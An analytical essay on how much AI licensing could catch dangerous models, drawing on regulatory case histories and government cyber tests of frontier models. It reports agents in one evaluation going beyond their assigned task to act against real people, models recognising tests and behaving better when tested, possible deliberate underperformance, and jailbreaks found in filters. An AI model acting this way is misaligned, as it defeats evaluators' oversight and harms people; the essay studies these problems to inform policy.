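The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut already had an operating licence when George Galatis, an engineer at its owner, Northeast Utilities, found a problem in March 1992. Workers refuelling the Unit 1 reactor routinely moved all of its hot fuel into a storage pool. The safety analysis behind the licence assumed that they would normally move only about a third, after letting it cool for longer. If the pool's cooling system had failed, the extra heat would have left less time to respond.

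Galatis spent about two years trying to persuade managers before taking the problem to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In August 1995 he and an activist group petitioned the NRC to suspend the licence. Its inspector general later found that NRC staff had known about the practice for years without treating it as a violation.

Unit 1 shut down for refuelling that November. In December the NRC told Northeast Utilities to show, before restarting the reactor, that it would operate within the terms of its licence. The reactor never restarted, and wider safety problems then kept the plant's other two reactors shut, one until 1998 and the other until 1999.

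The licence made Galatis's case much easier to prove. He could compare what the workers did with what the licence documents described, so he did not have to show that an accident was likely. But the NRC did not issue its demand until December 1995, almost two years after he first approached it. At that pace, an AI company that planned to release a model in six weeks would have released it long before the regulator acted.

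### What the four cases say about d

| Case | What insiders knew, and when | What the authority was told | Who exposed the problem | Time from inside knowledge to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 MAX | Slow pilot response from 2012; sensor risk from 2015 | Some officials heard of the wider role of MCAS; no evidence that any heard of the simulator result | Crash investigators, after two accidents | Over 6 years |
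| Volkswagen | Software to cheat the test, from about 2006 | Nothing about the software until 2015 | University researchers, then an employee | About 9 years |
| Thalidomide in the US | Probably nothing about birth defects | Too little evidence of safety | Doctors abroad | No inside knowledge; the FDA withheld approval for 14 months |
| Millstone | Fuel handling outside the licence's assumptions, from 1992 | Staff knew of the practice for years; Galatis complained in 1994 | An employee | Almost 4 years |

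Only the first three cases bear directly on d, because Millstone already had its licence. Approval stopped one of the three dangerous products. If these were three random cases, a standard 95% confidence interval for d would run from about 1% to 91%, which is so wide that it tells us almost nothing.

The cases are not a random sample, either. People remember the 737 MAX and Volkswagen because approval failed, and thalidomide because approval worked so dramatically. The sample leaves out routine successes, such as an aircraft maker quietly redesigning a part after a reviewer's question, which makes d look too low. It also leaves out deceptions that no one has discovered, which makes d look too high. There is no good way to tell which omission matters more.

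The cases are more useful for showing what d depends on. The EPA learned nothing from repeating a predictable test that the applicant had prepared for, while Kelsey, by refusing to approve a drug on weak evidence, prevented a danger that neither she nor the company had identified. An AI licensing authority could act like the EPA or like Kelsey.

### What government testers have found in AI

The UK's AI Security Institute is the most experienced government tester of frontier models. It studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years. Among other tests, it builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can break into them on its own.

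In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these attacks from start to finish. The AI Security Institute reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on a small, weakly defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

The institute then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberate weak point, which it expected to challenge models for some time. On December 1, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

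| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its earlier networks. The test still differed from an attack on a real company because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the testers intended. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the institute calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools or more time might reveal further abilities.

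These results are strong evidence that government testers can measure a dangerous ability. They are weaker evidence about d, because the British testers confirmed an ability that OpenAI had already disclosed. During the summer OpenAI said its own tests could not rule out that the unreleased Astra had reached "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety framework. It delayed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in its own documentation.

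Government testers have also found problems that companies missed, such as universal jailbreaks in unreleased filters from Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers may have missed a serious flaw in Claude Fable 5's safeguards, but there is still disagreement about how serious the weakness behind the June export order was.

### Too little time and borrowed information

The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI published the model's safety documentation on November 17, and the institute published its own results two weeks later. Four days were enough to test a model that succeeded every time, but might not be enough for one that succeeds rarely or needs a week of computing time. The institute says that GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, might have succeeded with more time or different instructions. A reviewer who had to decide after a short test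 could have approved a dangerous model.

Testers can also have accidents. In August 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone outside their assigned task and taken sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It could not resume most evaluations until around the start of October. If licences had depended on these tests, the government would have had to delay new models for weeks or approve them without the tests.

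Government agencies still have uneven access to models because companies mostly grant it voluntarily. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's testing institute could use Claude Mythos Preview, but the agency that helps defend American civilian networks could not. The White House was still negotiating with Anthropic. A licensing law could settle in advance which agencies get access.

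Brundage and colleagues point out that when outside assessors depend on a developer for private information, the developer can strongly influence what they assess, when they do it and what they publish. Outsiders who see only public documents cannot tell whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. A favourable assessment can also go out of date within days or weeks.

The invented company could take advantage of all this without lying. It could invite testers for four days, suggest they focus on cyberattacks, and give them a version of the model with unusually strict biology filters. The testers might then write an accurate report without mentioning pathogens.

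### Models that recognise a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test, but a capable AI model may learn to recognise safety tests without anyone intending it, because tests often look artificial. A test may include a convenient chance to misbehave, a fictional company or a question that few real users would ask.

In 2025 a team led by Joe Needham gave several models transcripts from both tests and real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given a random test transcript and a random real one, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have rated the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. The figure for people was 92%, and for random guessing it would be 50%. Models have become much more capable since then, and Jacob Coxon's remarks on leaving Anthropic suggest that they now recognise tests routinely.

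Whether a model recognises that it is being tested matters if this changes how it behaves. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model sometimes wrote that it seemed to be in a test. When researchers suppressed some of the internal signals linked to this recognition, the model behaved worse in some of the tests, so its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising them.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 5% of real tasks, but detects 80% of tests and behaves safely in those. It will then misbehave in only 1% of tests. A reviewer who runs 100 tests would have a 37% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, compared with 0.6% if the model could not detect tests.

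Tests of ability are less vulnerable, because a model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. But a model might deliberately do badly, which would make a failed attempt hard to interpret. Reviewers can reduce both problems by using tasks taken from real use and by checking records of what the model did inside the company before the company applied for a licence. The EPA took a similar approach after the Volkswagen scandal, when it told car makers to expect additional tests under less predictable conditions.

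### What a licence can compel

A licensing law could compel a company to hand over a version of the model without safeguards, give testers enough time, submit every test result and let its staff be interviewed. It could also punish false statements. These powers would have helped uncover the simulator result at Boeing, and would help uncover the pathogen test result at the invented company, because in both cases somebody had written the result down.

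No law can supply a valid test for a danger nobody has thought of. An authority can require many biology tests without learning whether a model would sabotage its successor. Even for a known danger, such as a model deceiving its developers, the best available test may be poor.

Insiders may not have thought of the danger either, but people who use a model every day may come across strange behaviour that nobody designed a test for. A reviewer who asks them open questions, such as what has surprised them about the model, could learn of dangers that the official tests don't cover.

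### Refusing an applicant who cannot show safety

Supporters of licensing can fairly reply that the authority does not have to find the danger. As Mark and Scher note, the company must demonstrate safety, and the authority can refuse if the company cannot. Kelsey had no proof that thalidomide harmed babies, and the law did not require her to have any.

This reply is strongest when the evidence is missing because the company did not look for it. If the invented company had run no biology tests, a reviewer could refuse to consider its application until it ran them. The reply is weaker when nobody knows how to produce the evidence, because the authority would then have to refuse every model, safe or dangerous.

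Suppose 1 in 100 models is dangerous and would do $1,000 billion of harm, and each of the other 99 would be worth $10 billion to society. Refusing to license any of the 100 would sacrifice $990 billion of benefits. If insiders would have stopped the dangerous model 10% of the time anyway, the refusals would prevent only $900 billion of expected harm, which is less than the benefits lost.

A temporary refusal is easier to justify. At $500 million per model per month, holding the 99 safe models for three months would cost about $149 billion. The delay is worthwhile if it gives reviewers at least a one-in-six chance of finding and stopping the dangerous model. Their chances would be better if they spent the three months on new tests or a limited release to vetted users than if they waited for paperwork.

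Medicine offers some evidence of the harm licensing can do. After the thalidomide scandal, Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more from going without new treatments than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Others attribute part of the drop to other causes. Patients who die for lack of a delayed drug are much harder to identify than the children thalidomide injured, and people who would have benefited from a delayed AI model would be similarly hard to identify.

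Slow rule-making would also weaken the advocates' reply. If an authority took a year to revise its required tests, it would be asking companies to prove that their new models lack the dangers of older ones.

### A rough value for d

The earlier estimates of what insiders know allow a rough calculation. Suppose that for 60 of every 100 dangerous models, somebody inside the company knows of the danger, and that insiders' reports stop 10 of these in time. That leaves 90 for licensing to catch, including 50 where somebody knows but no effective warning arrives and 40 where nobody has noticed the danger. The table gives guesses for three kinds of review.

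| Kind of review | Known dangers caught, out of 50 | Unnoticed dangers caught, out of 40 | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the company's own summary | 5 | 1 | 7% |
| Also runs standard tests for a few weeks | 20 | 7 | 30% |
| Also demands all records, interviews staff and refuses weak applications | 35 | 10 | 50% |

Known dangers are easier to catch because they have usually left evidence, such as a test result a reviewer can demand or an experiment they can repeat. The third review catches more unnoticed dangers mainly because it lets reviewers refuse a company that has not looked for them. Reviewers would also refuse more safe models, so this form of licensing would cost more than the other two.

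If insiders stop 10% of dangerous models and the other values are the same as in the first worked example, including a cost of $1 billion per model, a licence is worth having when d is above about 11%. A review that only reads summaries would fall below that threshold, while one that runs its own tests would be well above it. The third kind of review would still be worth having if its extra refusals and delays raised the cost to $4 billion per model. If dangerous models did $100 billion of harm on average instead of $1,000 billion, none of the three kinds would be worth $1 billion per model.
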